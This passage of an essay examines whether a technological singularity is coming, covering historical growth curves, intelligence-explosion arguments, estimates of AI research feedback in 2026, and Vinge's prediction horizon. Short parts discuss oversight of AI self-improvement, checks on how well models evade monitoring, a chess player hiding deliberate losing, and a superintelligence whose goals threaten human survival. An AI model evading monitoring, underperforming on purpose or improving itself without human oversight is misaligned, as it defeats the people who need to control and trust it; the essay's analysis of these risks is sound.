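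Roodman's own checks also show where the model goes wrong. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been refitted to include the earlier growth. From 1990 onwards, four data points in a row were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, but its predictions were too low during industrialisation and too high in recent decades.

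The near future will be a hard test of Roodman's model. His colleague Tom Davidson calculated in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043. Output doubled in the 19 years up to 2019, which is growth of less than 4% a year.

Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite either. He takes the result as a sign of instability, because a system that grows faster as it gets larger could shoot upwards, run into environmental limits or be wrecked by its own inventions. This is a reasonable reading of the model, though much vaguer than a predicted date. It also depends on whether the growth rate really did rise with the size of the economy for twelve thousand years.

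### Figures for people nobody counted

Ben Garfinkel doubted that the growth record points to a singularity. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he checked the sources of the ancient figures and found "very little empirical support" for a long hyperbolic trend. For example, Kremer's estimates for the whole period from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

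Estimates of output are no better. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* reports that the economic historian Gregory Clark described Angus Maddison's pre-1820 figures, which many researchers use, as "real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". Researchers estimate output for most of history by multiplying population by a subsistence income. A curve for ancient output therefore largely repeats the curve for ancient population, and the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

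Early population figures are imprecise. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, but Maddison's estimate is 231 million. One commenter on Garfinkel's post pointed out that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 could account for the apparent speed-up in growth between the ancient world and 1500. The same commenter noted that scholars often fill gaps in the data using their own ideas of how populations grow. A curve fitted to those figures may therefore just reproduce the scholars' assumptions.

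Garfinkel also objected to how people had fitted the curves. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a single step from a low rate to a high one would explain that at least as well as a hyperbola. The better archaeological data, including population estimates from radiocarbon dating, are if anything slightly inconsistent with a steady acceleration. He thought Kremer's model overstated invention's role in the growth of early farming societies. His estimate of one of the model's key parameters, based on more recent data, implied that the model might no longer predict hyperbolic growth.

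In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, when any b above 0 leads to a singularity. He also argued that saying a curve fits the data means little without specifying what the errors should look like. Otherwise, one could say that the outline of the Manhattan skyline fits too and call the differences noise. In a good model, the errors are unrelated to one another, so a curve that runs too low for fifty years in a row has the wrong shape. Kremer's was the only earlier study Roodman knew of that had checked this properly.

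Roodman's statistical point is right, but it also counts against his own model, because the model's errors for the nineteenth century and for the decades since 1990 come in runs. He acknowledged this and said growth may be best seen as speeding up in episodes.

Another objection to Garfinkel concerned the years after 1500. The figures for this period are much better, and they show the growth rate rising over several centuries, which a few successive periods of constant growth don't match well. The case for acceleration is therefore weaker without the ancient data, but much of it remains. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit. That seems fair for the record as a whole, but while there is good evidence for one great acceleration, it is little more than guesswork whether anything like it had been under way for the previous ten thousand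 years.

### A staircase instead of a curve

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided the same history into a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called growth modes, each much faster than the one before. By his later, rounded estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, 900 years under farming, and 15 years under industry.

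Hanson relied mainly on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also plots DeLong's estimates, and finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, as they would if growth were hyperbolic. The same estimates therefore support both a smooth acceleration and a series of abrupt jumps in the growth rate.

On Hanson's reading, growth should stay near its current rate while the present mode lasts, instead of creeping upwards, as AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains. But a new, much faster mode could begin. The move from foraging to farming made growth nearly 280 times as fast, and the move to industry made it about 60 times as fast. Another speed-up of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. In 2000 Hanson had estimated days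 or weeks, because in his fit the industrial economy doubled in less than 15 years. He thought the new mode might well appear within a century, since each earlier mode had enlarged the economy by a factor of a few hundred before the next took over.

Very little evidence supports this extrapolation. Three modes provide only two speed-ups, and one of them depends on the size of the Stone Age economy. The staircase also has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, with a rate for each step and a date for each change, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. However, historians have independent reasons to regard farming and industry as real changes in how people lived, so Hanson did not have to rely on the data alone to identify his steps.

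The staircase doesn't get rid of the singularity either, as Roodman noted in his reply to Garfinkel. Suppose every mode lasts for eight doublings, which makes the economy 256 times as large, and every new mode is 60 times as fast as the last. A mode that doubles the economy every three months is over in two years, the next takes 12 days, and the one after that takes about five hours. Infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time, as infinitely many doublings do on a hyperbola. To avoid infinity, there must be a reason for the steps to stop coming, and neither the smooth curve nor the staircase includes one.

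### Counting milestones

Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity in 2045, also drew on a much longer record. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots major events in the history of life and technology, with how long ago each happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the time by ten. The events fall close to a straight line, so the time between events seems to have shrunk steadily.

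A list of milestones depends on its compiler's judgment of what counts as one. Few people would list an improved type of hand axe from 400,000 years ago next to the personal computer, though the axe may have mattered as much to its users. Compilers know more about recent events and find them more important, so their lists get denser towards the present whether or not history has sped up. Population figures have many faults, but compiling them doesn't involve choosing which people are significant enough to count.

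Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, accepted milestone data but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen lists of milestones and measured complexity by how closely spaced they were. He fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve, and preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. His analysis shows that milestone data don't have to imply a singularity, but it is weak as a forecast. The midpoint of his curve, where change is fastest, falls at the end of his data, which is where S-curve fits tend to put it anyway. His milestones also depend on the compilers' judgement, as Kurzweil's do.

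Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made a different objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. As with the curve in Altman's essay, no moment on an exponential is special, so the singularity seems close from every point on it. Kelly called it a mirage that moves with us. If you extend the chart by ten years, the part that used to look vertical becomes flat and a new vertical part appears. Kurzweil's chart stopped some 30 years short of the present, and Kelly described how the blogger Kevin Drum had continued the line and found that the singularity fell at "now". Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin would have found it in 1800.

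Kelly is right that an exponential curve has no special date, but a hyperbola does have one, and it doesn't move with the observer. A straight line on Kurzweil's kind of chart indicates a hyperbola, not an exponential, so Kelly is confusing the two. One way to tell them apart is to calculate the date from the data available at different times and see whether it keeps receding. Von Foerster and colleagues did something close to this. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If the date moved with the observer, each of them would have found it shortly after their own time.

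Franklin's chart would have pointed to 1800 only because he would have chosen different milestones, many of them from the eighteenth century. Kelly's objection therefore holds against Kurzweil's chart, but mainly because of how people choose the events. It is much weaker against the population data, which pointed to roughly the same date for centuries, although that date turned out to be wrong for an unrelated reason.

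A reader later argued to Kelly that a sudden change in how society is organised doesn't require any particular growth rate. Kelly agreed, and said such a change could come at any time, long before a supposed singularity.

### What a good fit leaves open

A fitted curve can rule out some patterns of growth. For example, the economy can't have grown at one constant rate since the invention of farming, because at today's rate the ancient economy would have had to be absurdly small. But a rising growth rate doesn't show that growth feeds on itself.

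World economic growth can accelerate even if every region grows at a constant rate. Suppose there are two unconnected regions, one that starts with an output of 99 and grows at 0.1% a year, and another that starts at 1 and grows at 2%. World output grows at about 0.1% a year at first, 0.4% after 150 years and 1.5% after 300 years, when the fast region makes up most of the total. An analyst who had only the totals would see growth speed up twelve-fold and might well fit a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, although world growth can never exceed 2% in this example.

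Even when there is a real feedback loop, the growth curve doesn't show which part of it might break. In the usual account, more people produce more ideas, more ideas produce more output, and more output supports more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this loop to explain why world output sped up over ten thousand years, while output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for the past 150. He points to the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries grow richer. Once higher incomes no longer led parents to have more children, the link from output back to people was gone. Davidson argues that in the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth needs an ever larger number of researchers.

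On this account, past hyperbolic growth and the failure of von Foerster's forecast have the same explanation. If it is right, the old curve is a poor guide to the coming decades, because the loop that produced it is no longer complete. A new singularity would need something other than people to complete the loop, and the obvious candidate is AI that does research.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus asked what else would be true if computers were about to set off explosive growth, rather than extending a growth curve. Such growth depends mainly on whether computing can easily replace other inputs, especially human labour. If it can, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital, such as machines and software, rather than to workers. Nordhaus found that most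 of these signs were missing from the US data. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that the economy would need about a century to reach the point of take-off.

His data end before AI systems could do a day's work on their own, so the answer may have changed. But his tests can be repeated every year with new figures, and they would give some warning if the feedback loop were closing again. A curve fitted to twelve thousand years of output would give less warning, because it would barely move until the change was well under way.

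## Could machines that improve machines cause runaway progress?

If economic growth once sped up because more people had more ideas, it could speed up again if machines had the ideas. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing, described such a loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The key passage, which Thorstad quotes, comes to this:

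1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first step is a definition and the second is hard to deny, but the third is weaker. By definition the machine is better at design than humans, but it doesn't follow that it can design a machine better than itself. Even if it can, the gains may shrink with each generation. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10% better, which builds one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never end, but no machine in the series is more than 22% better than the first.

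The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His version runs:

1. Before long, there will be machines at least as intelligent as people.
2. If there are such machines, then soon afterwards there will be machines more intelligent than any person.
3. If there are those, then soon afterwards there will be machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

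Chalmers attached the words "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a natural disaster or a decision not to build the next machine. He also allowed for long timescales, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades.

The argument for runaway progress depends mostly on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that holds, the gains don't shrink from one generation to the next. At 10% per generation, the 73rd generation would be a thousand times as intelligent as the starting point, if intelligence can be meaningfully measured that way. In support, Chalmers observed that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an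 average person led to a very large difference in what they designed. This example supports the thesis well for the first step but less well for the fiftieth, because Turing entered a field where the easy ideas had not yet been found.

### What kind of explosion?

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons. Physicists write k for the average number of these that split another nucleus. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. A small lump of uranium loses too many neutrons through its surface, so k passes 1 only above a certain size, the critical mass. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that intelligence also has a k above 1, with each improvement setting off more than one further improvement.

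Chemical explosions also have a threshold. Hydrogen and oxygen can sit in the same flask for years until a spark makes a few molecules react and the heat sets off the rest. Both chemical and nuclear explosions end, either because the fuel runs out or because the bomb blows itself apart. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram split.

Good's conclusion depends on the chain reaction and the threshold, but his argument includes no equivalent of the fuel that an explosion consumes. That equivalent could be undiscovered improvements, training data or computing power for experiments, and much of the later debate is about how much of each is left.

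The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction misleads in two other ways. First, neutrons in the tenth generation travel no faster than those in the first, so with a constant k the reaction grows exponentially. Most writers on the intelligence explosion expect faster-than-exponential growth, because they think later generations of machines will work faster. Second, a nuclear reaction below the threshold stops, whereas research below the threshold only slows down.

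### A simple model of the loop

To put a number on the threshold, researchers need a measure of software quality. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, explains the usual one, which is that better software needs less computing power, or "compute", to reach the same level of capability. If a new training method gets the same result with half the compute, software quality has doubled.

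Now suppose that software quality rises as

(cumulative research)^r

where r measures how well research pays off. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as good. If r is 0.5, research has to quadruple to make software twice as good. Suppose also that AI does all the research and that the hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as good then gets twice as much research out of the same machines.

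Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, because the easy improvements have gone. But the research is going twice as fast. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Infinite after |
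|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years | never |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years | never |

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and the equation reaches infinity on a finite date, which has as little physical meaning as the one in von Foerster's population formula. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like a chain reaction with constant k. When r is 0.5, software improves by the same amount every year, so progress would not be explosive even if AI did all the research.

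Outcomes change gradually around the threshold of r = 1. Ten doublings take 25 years at r = 0.8 and about six years at r = 1.2, and progress anywhere in that range would be remarkable. Each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below 1, and less time when r is above 1.

### How large is r?

Tom Davidson, who analysed Roodman's growth model and now works at the research organisation Forethought, has written more than anyone on estimating r. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes the common method, which is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If a field's research effort doubles in a year and its software becomes four times as efficient, r is 2.

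The data for this are poor. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied several methods to fields such as computer vision, linear programming and the training of game-playing systems. Their estimates of r tended to be above 1, but some relied on only four or ten years of data, and the researchers warned of serious problems with every method. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a median estimate of 1.2 for r at the time when AI takes over the research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in under one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years' worth would.

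A range from 0.4 to 3.6 is wide enough to include both disappointing progress and catastrophe, which means nobody has yet measured which side of the threshold AI research is on.

There is also reason to think the estimates are too high, because many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with its predecessor, it reduced the compute needed about 6-fold in tiny experiments, 28-fold in experiments a hundred times larger, and, by extrapolation, 91-fold at the scale at which its inventors introduced it. Part of what looks like progress in software therefore comes from progress in hardware, and would be missing in a loop that runs on fixed hardware.

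Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months and add little compute between measurements. In his hypothetical example, a company's 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods on the larger training run of 2026, but only 2.5 times as efficient on 2025 hardware. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, that correction lowers it by about a quarter, so an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. The real correction may well be smaller, but with estimates this close to 1, even a modest bias could push them below 1. In November 2026 Davidson was still asking the companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

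A limited supply of new data may slow runaway progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on every combination of published methods and published data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. AI can help filter and sort text, so it could continue some of that progress. But part of the progress came from collecting more of the internet, which a company can do only once.

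### Harder ideas and scarce experiments

Thorstad's case against the intelligence explosion starts with how much growth it requires. Its advocates expect machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad argues that such claims start out improbable and so need very strong evidence. Thorstad does not think fast growth today is enough, because growth often slows, as population growth did.

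He then argues that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first and nobody puts them back, so the remaining ones are harder to catch. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept to Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, but doing so took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

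This is true, but it is weaker evidence against the loop than it seems. In every row of the table above, each doubling takes more research than the last. The loop can still run away if capacity grows faster than the research effort needed to increase it. In Thorstad's own example, chip capacity grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, which makes r roughly 5 in Davidson's formula. If chips could have designed and built their successors unaided, Moore's law would have been explosive despite the eighteenfold fall. They couldn't, because making chips takes factories as well as ideas.

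Bottlenecks are the more serious objection. If AI makes a fifth of a project a thousand times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project goes only 25% faster. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, applied this reasoning to AI companies and estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is one part of the labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

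Compute for experiments is the bottleneck that worries people most. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

On fixed hardware, doubling the labour then makes research 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55) instead of twice as fast. An estimate of r that doesn't already account for scarce experiments would have to exceed 1.8, rather than 1, for each doubling to take less time than the last.

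The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same machines can run more experiments. This is right if the results of small experiments carry over to large models, but they may not. For example, a researcher who tested the Transformer only at the smallest scale would have underestimated its benefit by a factor of about fifteen.

Thorstad also asks what "intelligence" could mean in these arguments. Computing hardware that doubles in power every two years for fifty years becomes about 33 million times as powerful, but hardly anyone would call the resulting machines 33 million times as intelligent. Similarly, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency might bring a moderate or a very large gain in what the best model can do. Defenders of the loop can reply that it depends on research output, however intelligence is measured. This reply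 defends the claim that progress would accelerate, but it doesn't support Chalmers's comparison with the mouse.

### Research at the AI companies in 2026

Thorstad published his paper in 2024, when AI did little AI research, but by 2026 it did enough to measure. METR spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

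Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

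*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But compute for the final training run is different from compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has good reason to buy more machines for experiments. When he accounts for this, his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

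Even the full 80% would be evidence of a loop in which hardware was also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Nobody has observed what happens when the software improves and the hardware doesn't, which is the case the simple model describes.

A single doubling of the pace isn't a runaway. The steam engine sped up coal mining, and more coal ran more steam engines, without runaway growth. A runaway would require a second and a third increase, each following sooner than the last. The title of Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concerns only the first increase. The subtitle draws the larger conclusion that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on whether r is above 1.

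In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, less than outsiders had assumed. This seems to favour a loop that runs on software alone, but Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Both can be true if companies now use compute mainly to find better methods, in which case the bottleneck has moved from the training run to the experiments that come before it.

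AI progress has sped up, but how much depends heavily on the measure. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that progress by this measure had been about seven times as fast since February 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that improvement on tests of ability sped up far less. Test scores can also rise while pretraining loss barely changes. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

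Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that three of four measures had accelerated, again because of reasoning models. This looks like one large invention by people, followed by steady progress at the new rate, whereas in a runaway the rate would keep increasing. However, a point on such an index has no fixed meaning, so a straight line on it could still be exponential growth in something else.

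Public models also lag behind the companies' internal ones. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Claude models, and the one from November scored clearly higher than Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release. If a feedback loop is forming, outsiders will see it some months late.

### A third of the famous problems

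Mathematics is the clearest case of machines overtaking people at research. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the spacing of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's internal models.

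Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the largest batch, papers by an OpenAI model on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and another 27% in special cases. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing time and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the batch were counterexamples, which suggests that the model's success wasn't simply due to skill at searching for them. In a wider set of problems, djbinder found that counterexamples were a slightly smaller share of AI's results than of human ones.

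These results challenge any prediction made in 2024 that machines would long remain assistants in research. They also came suddenly, as the word "explosion" suggests, since language models still struggled with word problems for schoolchildren in 2021.

But the October results are evidence for only one half of Good's argument. They show a machine surpassing people in a very hard intellectual activity, without showing that this activity leads to better machines. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expected some once mathematicians had understood the ideas. Mathematics is also the field where bottlenecks matter least, because a proof requires no laboratory and a computer can check it. AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and drug development, because computers can run the experiments but each one takes time on expensive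 machines.

The count cannot grow without limit because the list of problems is fixed. At the pace of those six months, the remaining 68 problems would be solved in about another year, though the hardest would presumably take much longer. The curve will therefore flatten into an S-curve, whatever happens to machine intelligence.

### If computing becomes cheap

Even if r is well above 1, the economy would not necessarily grow explosively. The economist John Quiggin (2026) argues in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that whether it does depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more computing people use as it gets cheaper. If the price halves and use doubles, the elasticity is about 1 and total spending stays the same.

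Quiggin thinks the elasticity has been very close to 1 for decades, so information technology's share of the economy has hardly changed while its price has collapsed. Even small departures from 1 have large effects when the price falls a lot. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, total spending on it would quadruple with an elasticity of 1.2 and fall to a quarter with an elasticity of 0.8.

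He sees two possible outcomes. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves most others much as they were. That would bring large benefits, but investors in data centres would lose most of their money. In November 2026 he found the second outcome a little more plausible, but acknowledged that no one could be sure.

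Much of Quiggin's essay dates from 2005, when he reviewed Kurzweil's book. The publisher's copy took six weeks to reach him in Australia from America, about as long as his great-grandfather's books would have taken by steamship. Cheap computing had not made delivery faster. A critic could answer that past computers replaced only a few kinds of work, so an elasticity measured on them may not apply to machines that can do most office jobs. That objection is fair, and it is why Quiggin makes an exception for superintelligent agents. But such machines would not speed up shipping unless they could also build and run better ships, and slow adoption outside the laboratories would delay even that.

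The economic question affects the technical one. If revenue disappoints, companies stop buying hardware, and progress has to continue on what they already own. That would be the first real test of whether machines can keep improving machines without additional hardware.

### The work that people still do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains far behind them in judgement about goals, such as which problems deserve work. The company's engineers deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though progress has increased by much less than that. Anthropic says that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people. It says that AI gaining this ability is not inevitable, but could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for.

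How much that missing judgement matters depends on where in the process it is needed. If choosing goals is 5% of the work and people must do all of it, even infinitely fast machines could make the whole process at most twenty times as fast. That would still fit two decades of research into a year. The 5% may also shrink, because AI companies are trying to automate this kind of work.

People also decide whether the loop runs. A nuclear reactor uses the same chain reaction as a bomb, but its operators hold k at 1 by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a similar control for AI, in which companies would agree on limits to pretraining loss and cross each one only when they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan agreed that the companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but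 thought pretraining loss alone was a poor gauge, because a company that had reached the limit could do more reinforcement learning, which adds ability without changing the loss and may carry risks of its own. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with checks on how well the models can evade monitoring and how much of the research AI is doing. It would also let independent evaluators see inside the companies.

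## Can we know anything about a future shaped by greater intelligence?

Limits on AI research, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing in November 2026, only help if people can tell roughly what the next system will do. Vernor Vinge's idea of a prediction horizon, which he took from black holes, implies that at some point they no longer can. Vinge came to the idea through fiction. In the 1960s he wanted to write a story about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence, and the magazine editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. By 1993 Vinge thought that science fiction writers in general felt "an opaque wall across the future".

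The argument for the wall has five steps:

1. To predict exactly how someone will solve a new problem, you have to find the same solution yourself.
2. If you can always do that, you are at least as good at solving such problems as they are.
3. So you can't reliably predict the solutions of a mind much smarter than yours.
4. Once such minds exist, their solutions will shape most of what happens.
5. So nobody today can foresee what happens after they arrive.

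The first three steps are sound, at least for exact predictions. The last is much weaker, because it could mean any of these:

- Nobody can foresee particular inventions, such as how a cure for cancer would work.
- Nobody can foresee the general outcome, such as whether people will be rich, free or extinct.
- Nobody can judge a present decision by its later effects.

Vinge's argument supports the claim about inventions, but that claim was true long before anyone worried about machines. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out in the 1950s that people can't predict future knowledge in detail, because doing so would mean they already had it. Nobody could have predicted the text of the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without proving the hypothesis, yet mathematicians had known for decades which other theorems would follow from it. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that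 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights". He was right about the kind of thing that would happen, though he couldn't have named the insights.

### The champion's moves and the result

Chess shows how someone can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. Under the usual rating system, a player whose rating is d points below the opponent's should score on average

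1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A club player with a rating of 1,500 who meets a champion with 2,800 should score about one point in 1,800 games. A spectator who barely knows the rules can make this forecast from the ratings alone, while having little idea which of thirty or so legal moves the champion will play next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky examined this kind of uncertainty in two blog posts in October 2008. Suppose the spectator assigns a probability to each of the champion's possible moves, and someone builds a machine that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator is equally unsure what the champion and the machine will do next, but should expect the champion to win and the machine to lose. Yudkowsky later used the name "Vingean uncertainty" for this state, in which we become less able to predict a mind's exact actions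 as it gets smarter, but more confident that it will get what it wants.

The spectator can forecast the chess champion's win from the ratings only because he knows she wants to win. If she is playing her grandchild and wants the child to enjoy the game, the ratings are useless. Her skill makes forecasting even harder, because she can hide that she is losing on purpose. Chess also has only three possible results, all known in advance, while nobody has such a list for the future of the world.

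Yudkowsky sees the chess case as a reason for alarm. If a far smarter system has a goal incompatible with human survival, we can predict that we will lose without being able to say how. This is a fair inference, but we need separate evidence that the system would have such a goal, because the gap in intelligence isn't evidence of it.

### Bostrom's 1998 essay

Ten years before Yudkowsky's posts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument about goals. Robin Hanson, the economist who divided history into growth modes, had asked a dozen or so writers to comment on Vinge's idea, and Bostrom replied with a short essay on whether a singularity must be unpredictable. He thought it a mistake to make unpredictability part of the definition. Taken strictly, the claim is that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, and then nobody would have any reason to try to make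 the singularity go well. (Nobody would have a reason to prevent it either. A complete sceptic about consequences has no more grounds for delaying the machines than for building them.)

Bostrom argued that people could foresee the general outcome by asking what the first superintelligences would value. Their makers would choose those values, and there might be only a few plausible candidates. A superintelligence with advanced technology could then arrange matter to suit its values, so history would lead to one of a small number of end states. Even someone who knew which values would prevail might not be able to picture the result. If the goal were to maximise pleasure, for example, it could be very hard to work out which physical structures would do that.

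All of this depends on the makers giving the machine the right values. In 1998, Bostrom treated mistakes as the exception. He wrote that a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many park benches as possible, but that it was hard to see why anyone would build one like that. By his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the difficulty of giving a machine the intended goal had become one of his main subjects. If makers can produce the park-bench machine by accident, their intentions are a poor guide to which future we will get.

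Bostrom (1997), in an e-mail headed *Re: Black Goo*, also pointed out that a singularity defined as the point where prediction fails is relative to the observer. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even if everyone else saw computing power explode.

### Physics, economics and selection

We can make some predictions without knowing what a superintelligence wants. If current physics is right, nothing travels faster than light, so no mind on Earth can learn of an event at the nearest star beyond the Sun until at least four years after it happens. Limits like this rule out some futures but leave an enormous range of possibilities.

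Bostrom has suggested that the very distant future may be "relatively easy to predict", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). If history started again, the industrial revolution might happen at another time or place, but after a hundred thousand years people would probably have made the same inventions. That may well be true, but it is little help with decisions people have to make this year.

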